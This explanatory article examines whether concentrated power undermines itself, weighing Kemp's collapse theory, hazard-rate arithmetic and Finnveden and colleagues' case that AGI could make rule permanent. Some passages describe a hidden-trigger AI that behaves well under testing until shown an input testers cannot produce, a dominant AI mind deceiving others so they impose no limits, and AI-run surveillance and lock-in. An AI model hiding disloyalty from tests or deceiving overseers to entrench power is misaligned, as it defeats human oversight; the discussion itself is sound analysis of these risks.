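# Does concentrated power undermine itself? Fragility, cascading failure and collapse

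## What it means for concentrated power to undermine itself

On the self-undermining view of power, tight control by a few people over a complex society makes that society fragile, so that failures spread, the society collapses and the people in control fall with it. On the rival durability view, a ruler who understands these dangers can guard against them and stay in power for a very long time. On a third view, the design view, concentration alone determines little, and the outcome depends on how much slack the society has, how its parts connect, and what happens when one of them breaks.

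The dispute bears directly on advanced AI. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes a worst case in which AI lets a single actor or a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Someone who believes that concentrated power undermines itself can accept that a group might seize power and disempower most people, and deny only that the arrangement would last. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that such an order would probably be hard to reverse. That would be a case of lock-in, in which some important feature of the future becomes very unlikely to change. If rule by a few instead reliably destroys itself, even a successful AI-backed coup would be temporary, though perhaps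 terrible.

### The terms

Stead and Hobbs adapt their definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber, so that an actor has power when it can secure the outcomes it favours, even over the resistance of others. Power concentration is the degree to which few actors can do this. For example, a landlord who owns every flat in a town can raise the rent even if the tenants object, because they can't move to another landlord's flat nearby, as they could if the town had fifty landlords. The controller is the person, group, firm, state or AI system that holds concentrated power.

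A socio-technical system consists of people, institutions and technology that depend on one another to work. Tap water, for example, needs pumps, electricity to drive them, crews to mend the pipes, and an office that collects the bills and pays the crews. Many such systems are also complex. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) quotes Herbert Simon's definition of a complex system as one with many parts that interact in ways that make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer, even for someone who understands each part.

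A system is fragile if it tends to stop working after a shock. A family with one old car and no bus stop nearby has a fragile commute, since one flat battery keeps everybody at home. A cascade is a failure or change of behaviour that spreads step by step from one part of a system to others. Kolt and colleagues give the example of power cuts that take down the internet, which causes further power cuts. A bank run is a cascade of behaviour, in which people queue because others are queuing.

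How a system fails depends heavily on how its parts connect. A hub is a part on which very many others depend, like an airport where half a country's passengers change planes. Coupling is how quickly and directly a disturbance in one part reaches another. Two trains are tightly coupled if passengers have four minutes to change between them, and loosely coupled if they have two hours. A common-mode failure happens when several parts fail at once because they share a flaw, as when one faulty update freezes every phone of the same model. It differs from a cascade because the phones don't need any contact with each other to fail together.

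Collapse is a fast, large and lasting loss of a system's function or of a state's authority. A bus company that cancels a day's services because of snow has had a failure. If it goes bankrupt within a month, sells its buses and leaves the town without a service for ten years, it has collapsed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate how long a collapse lasts from whether recovery is possible, since a society may eventually rebuild even if it takes centuries. The word "collapse" therefore leaves open whether the old order, or something much like it, returns.

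### Four claims in one sentence

"Concentrated power undermines itself" can mean any of the following, and people often slide from one to the next:

1. Concentration makes failures more frequent.
2. Concentration makes failures larger.
3. The failure removes the controller.
4. Concentration does not return afterwards.

Each needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise require arguments about AI catastrophe to include separate explanations of the first failure, how it spreads, why safeguards break down and why recovery becomes impossible.

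Suppose a national electricity monopoly blacks out its customers every week. It may keep all of them, because they have nowhere else to go. Suppose it then joins the regional grids into one, so that a fault that once blacked out a town blacks out the country. The same board may still be in charge the next morning. The customers are worse off, but the board has as much power as before, or more if frightened people now accept emergency rule. Failures can also become rarer while doing more damage overall. Ten faults a year that cost $1 million each come to $10 million a year, while one $1 billion fault every fifty years averages $20 million a year. A controller who points to a long quiet period has shown that failures are rare, but the expected damage may still be greater.

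Concentrated power undermines itself only if the way it works causes a failure that removes whoever holds it. For example, a tyrant's officials may be so afraid of him that they hide a famine from him until the army mutinies and overthrows him. A tyrant who dies of pneumonia also loses power, but not because of how he ruled.

When one controller is removed, another can take the position. After protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, clerics seized power and built a new autocracy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 and found that more than half of the breakdowns led to another autocracy. To show that hierarchy itself is unstable, one has to show both that failures remove controllers and that nobody replaces them.

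### Undermined for whom?

A ruler is a person who loses power by losing office. Geddes and colleagues define a regime as the set of basic rules, formal and informal, that determine which interests the leadership group represents and whether those interests can constrain the dictator. A state is the apparatus that governs a territory, including its courts, army and tax offices, and it can outlast many regimes. Hierarchy is the rule of many people by a few, whoever those few are. The people ruled have their own interests in what happens to each of these.

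Iran shows that a regime can survive the loss of its ruler, and that a state and a hierarchy can survive the end of a regime. Geddes and colleagues count two autocratic regimes in the country since 1925, the monarchy and the Islamic Republic, with no democratic interlude. The 1979 revolution ended a ruler and a regime, but an Iranian state and a hierarchy remained. In 2026 only the ruler was lost. US and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, and on 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the body that selects the leader, chose his son Mojtaba, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. In *Iran after Khamenei*, Parchizadeh (2026) argues that the regime survived because it was prepared. The constitution provides for interim leadership and succession, and the security establishment has parallel chains of authority.

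It may be too early to say that the Iranian regime survived Khamenei's death. Gulf News' *Unseen for nine months* reports that the new leader had yet to appear in public more than nine months after the war began, and Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, treat his invisibility as a problem for the Islamic Republic. Parchizadeh sees power moving to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the regime's military force. Geddes and colleagues count a regime as over when the ruling group markedly changes the basic rules for choosing leaders and policies. If the Guards have in effect taken over that choice, a later historian could reasonably date the end of the regime to 2026. Foreign strikes killed Khamenei, so the case tests how well a regime absorbs the loss of its ruler but is poor evidence on whether his power undermined itself.

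How often a regime ends with its leader's rule depends on the type of autocracy. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime. About 5% of monarchs were ousted each year, while about 2% of monarchies ended. In personalist dictatorships, where one leader has discretion over policy and appointments, the two rates were similar, so the regime usually ends when its leader is ousted. Losing office was also more dangerous for personalist leaders, 69% of whom faced exile, prison or death afterward, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

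The fall of the controller may help or harm the people ruled. If the state collapses too, they may lose their clinics and water supply, while the controller may well escape. People can also lose out without any collapse, even under a system that works very smoothly. Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment, in which humans remain numerous and even prosperous but have forever lost any meaningful influence over the direction of civilization.

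### The hazard rate

The hazard rate makes the claim that power "lasts" more precise. It is the chance that a power that has survived until now ends in the next year. If the hazard h is the same every year, the mean life is 1/h years, and the chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)^t, which is very close to e^(−ht) when h is small.

| Yearly hazard | Mean life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
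|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 50 years | about 2 in a billion | effectively nil |
| 1 in 300 | 300 years | about 3.6% | effectively nil |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | about 90% | effectively nil |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million years | about 99.9% | about 37% |

The top row is roughly the rate that Geddes and colleagues found for monarchies; military regimes ended far faster, at about 13% a year. At a yearly hazard of 1 in 300, half of all regimes would end by about year 208, but a few long survivors would raise the mean life to 300 years. To have a realistic chance of lasting a million years, a regime needs a yearly hazard near one in a million, and even then it would probably end sooner. These figures assume a constant hazard, but real hazards may change over time. A new regime may be in most danger in its first years, or its problems may build up as it ages.

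Simple arithmetic relates the four claims. If serious failures happen f times a year, and each has a chance p of removing the controller, they add about f × p to the controller's annual risk of removal. One serious failure a decade, each with a 1 in 30 chance of removing the controller, adds 1 in 300 a year. Twice as many failures would double that. Larger failures increase the risk only if they raise p, and if p is zero, no number of failures will remove the controller. Whether concentrated power returns after a controller falls is a separate question. If regimes last 300 years on average and a new one arises after ten years of disorder, people live under concentrated power about 97% of the time, even though each regime eventually falls.

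The end of past regimes doesn't show how long a new one will last, even if we set aside the regimes still in power. People often answer worries about permanent rule by saying that every past regime ended, so the next one will too. But a regime that faces the same chance of ending in every period will eventually end, whether that chance is one in 300 or one in a million. The measured lifespans of past states are much better evidence, but they apply to a new regime only if the causes that ended those states still operate.

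Hazards from separate causes roughly add together. If revolt, disputed succession and conquest each contribute 1 in 900 a year, the total is 1 in 300, and a controller who eliminates two of them lasts 900 years on average. 80,000 Hours argues that advanced AI could reduce all three hazards. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting, AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after his death, and a single global power would have no outside enemy.

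This should also reduce confidence in the durability view. Cutting the annual hazard from 1 in 300 to one in a million means removing 99.97% of it, and a single overlooked cause with a hazard of 1 in 10,000 would bring the mean lifetime below 10,000 years. Still, uncertainty about the hazard favours long survival more than one might expect. Someone who gives 90% credence to a hazard of 1 in 300 and 10% to one in a million should put the chance of lasting a million years at about 3.7%, almost all of which comes from the one-in-a-million case.

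History cannot settle which hazard applies at this scale. Geddes and colleagues' data set covers 4,587 country-years. Even if no regime had ended in that time and the hazard had been constant, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it was below about 1 in 1,500 per year. Showing with the same confidence that it was below one in a million would take around three million regime-years without a single ending. Anyone who claims that a future order could last that long, or that it must fall within a century, has to argue from which causes of failure would remain and how strong they would be.

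## The view that domination brings about its own collapse

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that societies ruled by force exhaust the people and resources that support them. Two little-known writers have made related arguments about artificial minds on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. An obvious difficulty for this view is that the powerful can often shift the harm they cause onto others, and rulers who always manage to do so may stay in power.

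### Goliaths and what feeds them

A dominance hierarchy is a ranking that the people at the top enforce with violence. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp defined a Goliath as a society built from several such hierarchies. In Rome, for example, the imperial government had power over its subjects, masters over slaves, men over women and the rich over the poor. Kemp chose the name because most of these societies began in the Bronze Age, rest on violence and are surprisingly fragile, like the giant David killed with a stone.

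Kemp thinks the kind of crop people grew mattered more to the rise of hierarchy than the need for managers to handle a farming surplus, which is the usual explanation. People in Papua New Guinea took up farming about as early as the Egyptians did, but they grew bananas, yam and taro, which don't keep for long, and they never formed a state. Wheat ripens in plain view at a known time and keeps for years, so a tax collector knows when to come and can store what he takes. Kemp calls such goods lootable, meaning easy to see, steal and store. Hierarchy also grows more easily where a small group can monopolise the best weapons, such as bronze swords, and where people can't easily leave, which he calls "caged land".

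Once a Goliath exists, people with power use it to gain more. Rich people can buy land, hire lobbyists or pay private armies, and elites take a growing share of what everyone else produces. This leads to what Kemp calls "diminishing returns on extraction". Rome's early conquests paid for free grain and let the city abolish taxes. Later conquests were farther away and needed a bigger army with longer supply lines, while the silver mines in Spain ran low. Kemp adds the historian Peter Turchin's idea that the rich multiply faster than the high offices they compete for, so some of the losers turn to coups and rebellions and can recruit from an impoverished population. A war, drought or epidemic then brings down a state that might once have survived it.

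In Kemp's account, the earliest cities failed for simpler reasons. Their inhabitants were not yet used to being ruled, and their rulers had few ways to stop them from leaving or rebelling. Publishers Weekly's short review, *Goliath’s Curse*, gives his example of Çatalhöyük in modern Turkey, which emptied quickly after signs of a new elite appeared. The order of events fits his theory but can't by itself rule out another cause at about the same time.

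Kemp argues that elites fail to save themselves because of oligarchy. The people who make the decisions are shielded from the early damage, would lose from reform, and mostly listen to people like themselves. He cites the anthropologist Peter Peregrine, who found that more inclusive societies coped better with ancient changes in climate. That supports the claim that narrow rule makes societies brittle, but it doesn't show that the rulers lost power as a result. Kemp also mentions a modern study of natural disasters in which democracy and state capacity were both associated with resilience, so a very capable autocracy might make up for some of the resilience it loses by being autocratic.

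In its summary of *Goliath's Curse*, Penguin Random House claims that all Goliaths contain the seeds of their own demise, which is stronger than Kemp's evidence allows. Kemp used a database of roughly 440 states and the reasons scholars have given for their ends. He says that only a small part of those endings were collapses in his sense, where several power structures fall apart together. The other endings support his view only where the way the state was run caused them. In *Goliath's curse*, a review in Open Forum, the palaeontologist John Long reports that Kemp blames outsiders for the collapse of Easter Island, through European slave-taking and disease. Long adds that Jared Diamond, whose *Collapse* made the island a parable of self-inflicted ruin, still stresses deforestation.

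Ted Trainer, a social scientist at the University of New South Wales, is more critical. In *Goliath's Curse* (Resilience, 2026), he accepts that elites reshape societies for their own benefit until those societies fail, but he finds Kemp's account of the origin of the state debatable and his remedies naive. For example, he asks how anyone could introduce the wealth taxes Kemp proposes in a society that a Goliath already controls. This objection to the remedies is fair, but it helps the theory, because a society whose elite can block every reform will not correct itself.

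Kemp also allows for an exception to his rule. He describes a "silicon Goliath", in which mass surveillance replaces caged land, autonomous weapons replace bronze swords, and rulers loot data instead of grain. He thinks global collapse is the most likely future, but if humanity avoids it, he expects this kind of domination rather than freedom. The global collapse he fears comes largely from arms races between rival powers. A single world government would have no rivals, so this part of the theory wouldn't apply to it.

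### Societies of artificial minds

*Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* is a forum essay whose author says they drafted it with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8 Max, and endorse its content. It describes a hypothetical society without greed or stupidity, in which equally brilliant artificial minds want only to go on existing and improving. They share a finite supply of compute (processing power and energy) and learn from one another's different approaches. One mind gets slightly ahead and repeatedly uses its lead to acquire more compute, until it has crowded out the rest. The others suffer first, and the dominant mind suffers later, when it has overused the supply and lost the variety of minds it was learning from.

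The dominant mind can foresee all this but, according to the author, still has no reason to stop, because dominance includes the power to decide who bears the losses. It expects, correctly, to shift them onto others or beyond the period it cares about. The author therefore looks to everyone else for a remedy. Since no mind knows which of them will become dominant, all of them could accept a rule that limits whichever one does. A cap on compute alone would fail, because the advantage would move to data, algorithms or influence over the rules. A clever mind could also persuade the others that nothing was wrong, but persuasion could not relieve an energy shortage. If the others impose no limit in time, the physical shortage eventually will, with much greater losses.

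*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* treats cooperation as the attractor for complex systems, meaning the state they tend to move towards from many starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Its author, who has no academic credentials and also worked with Claude, draws on the biologist Michael Levin, who describes cancer as a cell losing its connection to the larger body and pursuing its own growth. On this view, a superintelligence that dominated everything around it would be like a tumour, destroying what keeps it alive. The author expects a superintelligence that grew out of today's language models to understand this and cooperate.

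In the first essay, a perfect reasoner foresees the collapse and carries on, but the second author considers foreseeing it a strong reason to stop. If the second author is right, a sufficiently intelligent ruler would reform before it fell, which does not support the claim that domination ends in ruin. The second author also does not expect human rulers to fail predictably. The main danger in that essay is that people will use narrower AI systems to concentrate power before any benevolent superintelligence exists.

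Cooperation can also coexist with domination. Kemp points out that fossil fuel companies compete for customers but still lobby together against climate policy. Elites can cooperate well with one another at everyone else's expense, so a system that settles into cooperation might settle into this kind.

### The argument step by step

The reasoning that Kemp and the first forum author largely share can be set out as six premises:

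1. Control loses correction. People stop reporting bad news to the controller, or lose the means to act on it.
2. Dependence gathers on few points. As alternatives disappear, more of society relies on the same offices, suppliers or machines.
3. Extraction weakens the base. The controller takes more from workers, land or equipment than they can replace.
4. Shocks spread. A failure that would once have hurt one district now hurts many.
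5. The damage reaches the controller.
6. The controller cannot or will not stop in time.

If all six are true, the controller falls, though they don't say how soon or whether another takes over.

The argument doesn't need all six premises in every case. Premises 2 and 4 describe a sudden failure that spreads, which can be studied with network models, while premise 3 describes slow exhaustion, and a ruler could fall either way. But both routes depend on premises 5 and 6, so someone who believes that concentrated power can last may accept the first four and deny only that the harm ever reaches the ruler, or that the ruler fails to act on it.

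For the first premise, it matters who loses the information. In the essay about equal minds, the dominant mind deceives the others so that they won't demand limits. This keeps them from correcting it, but it may still see the situation clearly and correct course itself. It is unable to stop only if it is misinformed too. Kemp's oligarchs are closer to this case, because they listen mainly to each other.

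Premise 5 can be true of a ruler but false of the people around him. Kemp said on The Great Simplification that when the Western Roman Empire fell, an aristocrat in France might have noticed little beyond a change in the tax collector's language. The empire's government fell, but much of the class that had profited from the empire survived. This may support the view that concentrated power undermines itself. Nobles who expect to outlive the empire have little reason to give up their estates to save it, so they can shift losses onto the emperor as well as the peasants. This support is much weaker if the controller no longer needs nobles.

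### If others pay, why does the controller lose?

Suppose a mill owner saves $10 million a year by dumping dye into a river, causing $50 million of damage to the town downstream. He lives upstream and drinks clean water, so the town's losses don't by themselves ruin him or make him stop. The damage reaches him only if he needs something from the town. If his workers live there and fall ill, his mill will close unless he can replace them with workers from elsewhere or with machines.

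So the argument must also assume a shared base that the controller can't do without, that domination uses up faster than it recovers, and that nothing can replace in time. All three conditions are necessary. For example, a reserve of 1,000 units that regrows by 20 a year will run out after a century if a ruler takes 30 a year, but it will last indefinitely if he takes 20. For collapse to follow, domination must therefore take more than the base regrows, not just a large amount.

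Past rulers needed farmers to feed them, taxpayers to fund them and soldiers to fight for them, so their obvious shared base was people. Kemp says late Roman taxes made it so hard to raise large families on farms that the state came to rely on German mercenaries. In this example the base wore away, but the state found a substitute, at least for a while. The machine workers and soldiers that 80,000 Hours expects might be a much better substitute.

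*Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* offers two candidates for the base that a dominant mind depends on, physical supply and the diversity of minds. The essay compares the dominant mind to a predator that eats all its prey, but a mind that takes control of all the computers still has them, so something else would have to make the supply run out. Diversity is a better candidate, because crowding out other minds destroys it directly. Even so, losing diversity might only make the dominant mind learn more slowly, unless it met a problem that it couldn't solve alone. The dominant mind might also keep its power without destroying diversity. The essay describes a dominant agent that leaves others free on every question it doesn't care about, and such an agent could go on learning from them.

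A defender of this view could reply that no controller can replace everything he depends on. A ruler who replaces farmers with robots still needs energy, materials and repairs to keep the robots running. But robots and their supplies may be far easier to sustain than farmers were, because robots don't flee high taxes and the ruler can limit how fast he wears them out. His physical dependence shows that he could be ruined, but to show that he will be, the defender needs to explain why he would keep depleting what he depends on.

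Premise 6 creates a problem for the argument. The author concedes that restraint becomes rational once the winner can no longer shift the collapse onto others or escape it. A winner who can still do either needn't fall. But an irreplaceable shared base makes both impossible, which gives the winner a good reason to stop. Rulers have sometimes acted on that reason. In Resilience, Trainer recounts the economist Michael Hudson's argument that creditors in earlier societies took farmers' land and enslaved debtors, until the king was short of workers, taxes and soldiers. Hudson thinks debt destroyed whole empires this way, but that rulers often responded by cancelling all debts.

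Impatience is one reason a controller might see ruin coming and carry on. In a simple example, a restrained ruler takes 1 unit a year for ever, while a greedy one takes 2 units a year until year T and nothing afterwards. If the ruler discounts the future at a rate r, restraint is worth 1/r and greed is worth 2(1 − e^(−rT))/r, so greed is worth more whenever T is greater than (ln 2)/r. That threshold is about 14 years at a discount rate of 5% a year and about 690 years at 0.1%. A ruler who doesn't discount the future at all should never choose greed. An elderly king may well be impatient enough to choose it, but a mind that wants to go on existing, as the essay stipulates, has no obvious reason to be that impatient.

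Rivalry is another explanation. Each member of an oligarchy may know that they are jointly ruining the country and still keep taking, because the others will grab whatever one leaves. This explanation fits competing nobles or companies well, but it doesn't apply to a controller who has eliminated every competitor. If that controller is also patient, a defender of the view has to rely mostly on the controller's ignorance. The controller might still ruin itself by misjudging how much of the base was left, or by destroying something before learning that it couldn't be replaced.

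## The view that concentrated control can be made to last

Defenders of the view that concentrated control can last start with a patient ruler who has no rivals. Such a ruler has little reason to ruin what he depends on, so he is the hardest case for anyone who thinks domination destroys itself. The defenders argue that past regimes fell because of particular weaknesses, such as mortal leaders and disloyal soldiers, and that technology could remove those weaknesses. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives an especially detailed version of this argument, which builds on two older ideas.

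### A ruler without rivals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of rule a "singleton", which he defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine.

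Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He added that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. An agency that can prevent all threats to itself is stable by definition, so this leaves open whether any real government could acquire that ability and keep it.

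Bostrom also pointed out that if one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake or invade it, and its reformers can point to better-run countries. None of this can happen when a singleton governs everybody. Such a society would be worse at correcting its mistakes, as the self-undermining view predicts, but several of the ways in which mistakes have brought down rulers would also be gone.

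In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered the case of a totalitarian world government. In chapter highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), he asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived for inherent reasons or by accident. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao's death.

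Caplan concluded that a totalitarian state's long-term survival depends mainly on succession, which poses a dilemma. The state needs successors who still believe in the system, but while freer countries exist, it must either let its future leaders learn from those countries, and so become demoralised, or fall behind. A world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no freer country to learn from. Caplan therefore saw great danger in technology that helps to solve the succession problem and in political movement towards world government.

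### Preserving a goal

Finnveden and colleagues assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which they define as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that an institution could then preserve its goals for a very long time without losing any detail, and could staff itself with AI systems that pursue those goals faithfully. They also argue that the institution could defend itself for at least millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and arm it.

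A founder's wishes usually become less clear as they pass from one generation to the next. Writing them down helps, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind, such as a detailed computer copy of a human brain or an AI system that has spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders. When a new dilemma arose, officials could start up a fresh copy and ask it.

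A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and hardware sometimes corrupts digits. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and use the majority value for each digit. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent chance p = 1% of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, and the probability of that is 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. Better codes achieve the same reliability with less repetition. For long messages, a theorem in information theory guarantees that the error rate can be made as low as one likes while lengthening the message by only a constant factor.

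Running a mind is harder than storing one, because an early mistake can corrupt everything that follows. A remedy that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann is to split the computation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on only the most common answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that n machines together get an operation wrong with probability 10^(−n). A computation with w operations then fails with probability at most w × 10^(−n), so keeping that below one in a million takes log₁₀(w) + 6 machines. A trillion operations need 18 machines, and a trillion times as many need 30, which is less than double. Since the machines repeat each operation roughly log w times, the total computation grows in proportion to w log w, compared with w without error correction.

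This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so Finnveden and colleagues would spread copies around the world and replace any that were lost. If three sites each had a 1% yearly chance of destruction, and the institution rebuilt lost sites every January, it would lose all three in the same year only about once in a million years. This figure holds only for accidents that strike one site at a time, and adding copies would not protect against a flaw they all shared.

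### Carrying it out

A preserved goal achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it, and until now that has meant persuading or paying many people. In *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay written at OpenAI, Dean argues that political power has always needed soldiers, police and officials who cooperate, and taxpayers willing to fund them. He thinks machines may soon do the fighting and much of the administration, while data centres supply the revenue. A ruler would then no longer need to bargain with society to stay in power.

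AI staff are central to the case made by Finnveden and colleagues. Human officials want things such as status and survival, which compete with their employer's goals. An AI official could pursue its assigned goal more single-mindedly. Its supervisors could also test it in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps read its thoughts directly.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has applied a similar point to the size of organisations. A large company pays for auditors and layers of managers partly because its members want different things. A branch manager, for example, may hide losses to protect her bonus. Copies of a single AI that all work for the same goal would have no such conflicts, which would remove one of the main limits on an organisation's size. This matters for a world government, which would be larger than any organisation in history. But size causes other problems too. Even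 perfectly loyal copies have to tell one another what they have seen, and the copy in the capital may not know which local details to ask for.

All of this requires AI systems that are aligned, meaning that they competently pursue the intended goal and any failures are accidents rather than sabotage. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to ensure this, but they think lock-in needs only a fairly easy version of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. An institution that could ban competing AI systems could also use slow and expensive safety methods. Its founders might accept AI systems whose values were merely close to their own, since the alternative is to trust many generations of human successors.

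If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world. Such a failure might change who holds control without making that control less durable, but they don't examine whether rule by misaligned AI systems would be stable.

Even an aligned system might not stay aligned. Error correction protects a goal from faulty hardware, but it can't stop an AI system from changing its values because of something it has learned correctly. Staff who never learned anything would be useless, so the institution can't simply forbid learning. Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards:

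- For an important decision, the institution starts up fresh copies of the original system, which have had no time to drift. It briefs them in different ways and lets them argue.
- It regularly resets systems that do routine work to a state that it has already tested.
- Where a job takes long experience, as in engineering, copies that have spent much less time on the subject have to approve every new design.
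- Many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question, and the majority decides.

Voting protects against drift only when the copies drift independently. If each of 101 copies has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, a majority will almost never have done so. But if one clever argument persuades every copy, they will vote 101 to 0 for the wrong answer. The institution would then have to rely on other safeguards, such as supervisors that haven't heard the argument. Those supervisors might also reject good arguments, which would be a serious flaw in a government but wouldn't threaten its stability.

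Testing can also miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it meets an input the testers can't produce. For example, the two prime factors of a very large number can be hard to find but easy to check. A system could wait until someone showed it those factors, which no test could have included. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise a system whenever it met such an input, and would inspect its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. That inspection requires a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this understanding could eventually achieve it.

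As a last resort, the institution could ban philosophical enquiry that might unsettle its staff, or halt all technological and social change so that hardly any new dilemmas arose. If it halted technology before it could leave Earth, it would die when the planet became uninhabitable. But the Sun should allow complex life for another one to two billion years, so even a completely stagnant society could last for millions of years.

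Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this part of their case than of the rest. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any unwanted internal drift, and they know of no credible objection to total stability. But they say they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. This gap is substantial because over a million years even a small overlooked hazard could be fatal.

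### Keeping others from disrupting it

The rest of the argument is about what Finnveden and colleagues call a dominant institution, one that has uncontested military and economic superiority, can produce as many aligned AI systems as it needs, and tries to stay in power for as long as possible. No such institution exists today. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%.

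A dominant institution would not need its subjects, because AI systems would command its forces, generate its electricity and make its spare parts. People could not bring it down by going on strike and would have to attack it. On this view, harm to the population need not eventually reach the controller, contrary to the argument that concentrated power undermines itself.

To prevent attacks, the institution could in principle assign an AI system to watch each person 24 hours a day. Finnveden and colleagues use an estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $87,600 a year. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 every decade. If it kept falling at the slowest of those rates,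 the yearly cost would be about $19 trillion after twenty years. At the fastest, it would be about $2 trillion after ten. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to make computing cheaper still and the world much richer, so that even this much surveillance would take only a small share of output.

They doubt that an institution would need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space that it didn't control. It might not have to censor political ideas, since its AI staff would stay loyal whatever the public thought. It could even let people vote to change its policies while making revolution impossible.

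Natural disasters are a smaller threat, but even a small yearly risk matters over such long timescales. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural catastrophes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. That is about one in a million a year, which would give civilisation an average life of only a million years. They argue that a civilisation of machines would be much safer. The largest asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly because dust blocks sunlight and crops fail, but machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

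Cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control is needed. They suggest that some hacks might cause worldwide damage in a very centralised world but not in a more decentralised one. This concession matters because such an attack would exploit the institution's own concentration. Spare copies in distant places would offer little protection if the same attack worked on all of them. They also make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be just as powerful, but expect any meeting to be billions of years away.

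### The causes that ended earlier regimes

Finnveden and colleagues list four causes of past instability and explain how each might lose its force.

| Past cause | Examples | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Nazi Germany's defeat; the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs | A world government, or some other way of unifying the world |
| Ageing and death | Changes of course after Stalin and Mao died | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI leaders that exist in many copies |
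| New technology and values | Farming, which favoured hierarchy; printing, which helped to spread Protestantism | The invention of all major technologies, or a lead too large for any new one to overturn |
| Internal rebellion | Coups by the army or security forces; popular revolutions | Loyal AI systems in place of human supporters, and far more force than any rebels have |

Some entries are more speculative than others. A world government would at least be a familiar kind of institution on a larger scale. Finnveden and colleagues argue that we can learn little from its absence so far, because the technology to run one hasn't existed for long. The idea that inventors might one day run out of major technologies is harder to assess. However, an institution could be secure before then if its lead were so large that no invention could help a weak faction overtake it.

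It is also unclear how much each remedy would achieve. Finnveden and colleagues report Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also mention Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be true if most dictators lose office for reasons other than old age, while the few who die in office leave successors who change course. Ending ageing would then do a lot to preserve the values of a secure ruler, but very little for an insecure one, who would still face coups.

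The list omits what Luke Kemp considers the main cause of collapse, the exhaustion of the people and resources that support a regime. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. They use it to show that past instability is weak evidence about a future in which these causes no longer operate, and it supports that limited conclusion. They would probably reply to Kemp that AI workers can replace exhausted farmers and soldiers.

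### From possible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lasting control is feasible, rather than that anyone will establish it. They are especially confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and lasts for millions of years. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they are more confident that this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20%.

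They do give some reasons why people might want such an institution. Some past dictators wished to control the distant future, and many groups would like to permanently prevent certain catastrophes. AGI might also speed up wars and shifts of power so much that leaders would need a far more stable order just to survive their natural lifetimes. A government could build this stability in stages, making itself secure for a few decades and then using that time to become secure for a few centuries.

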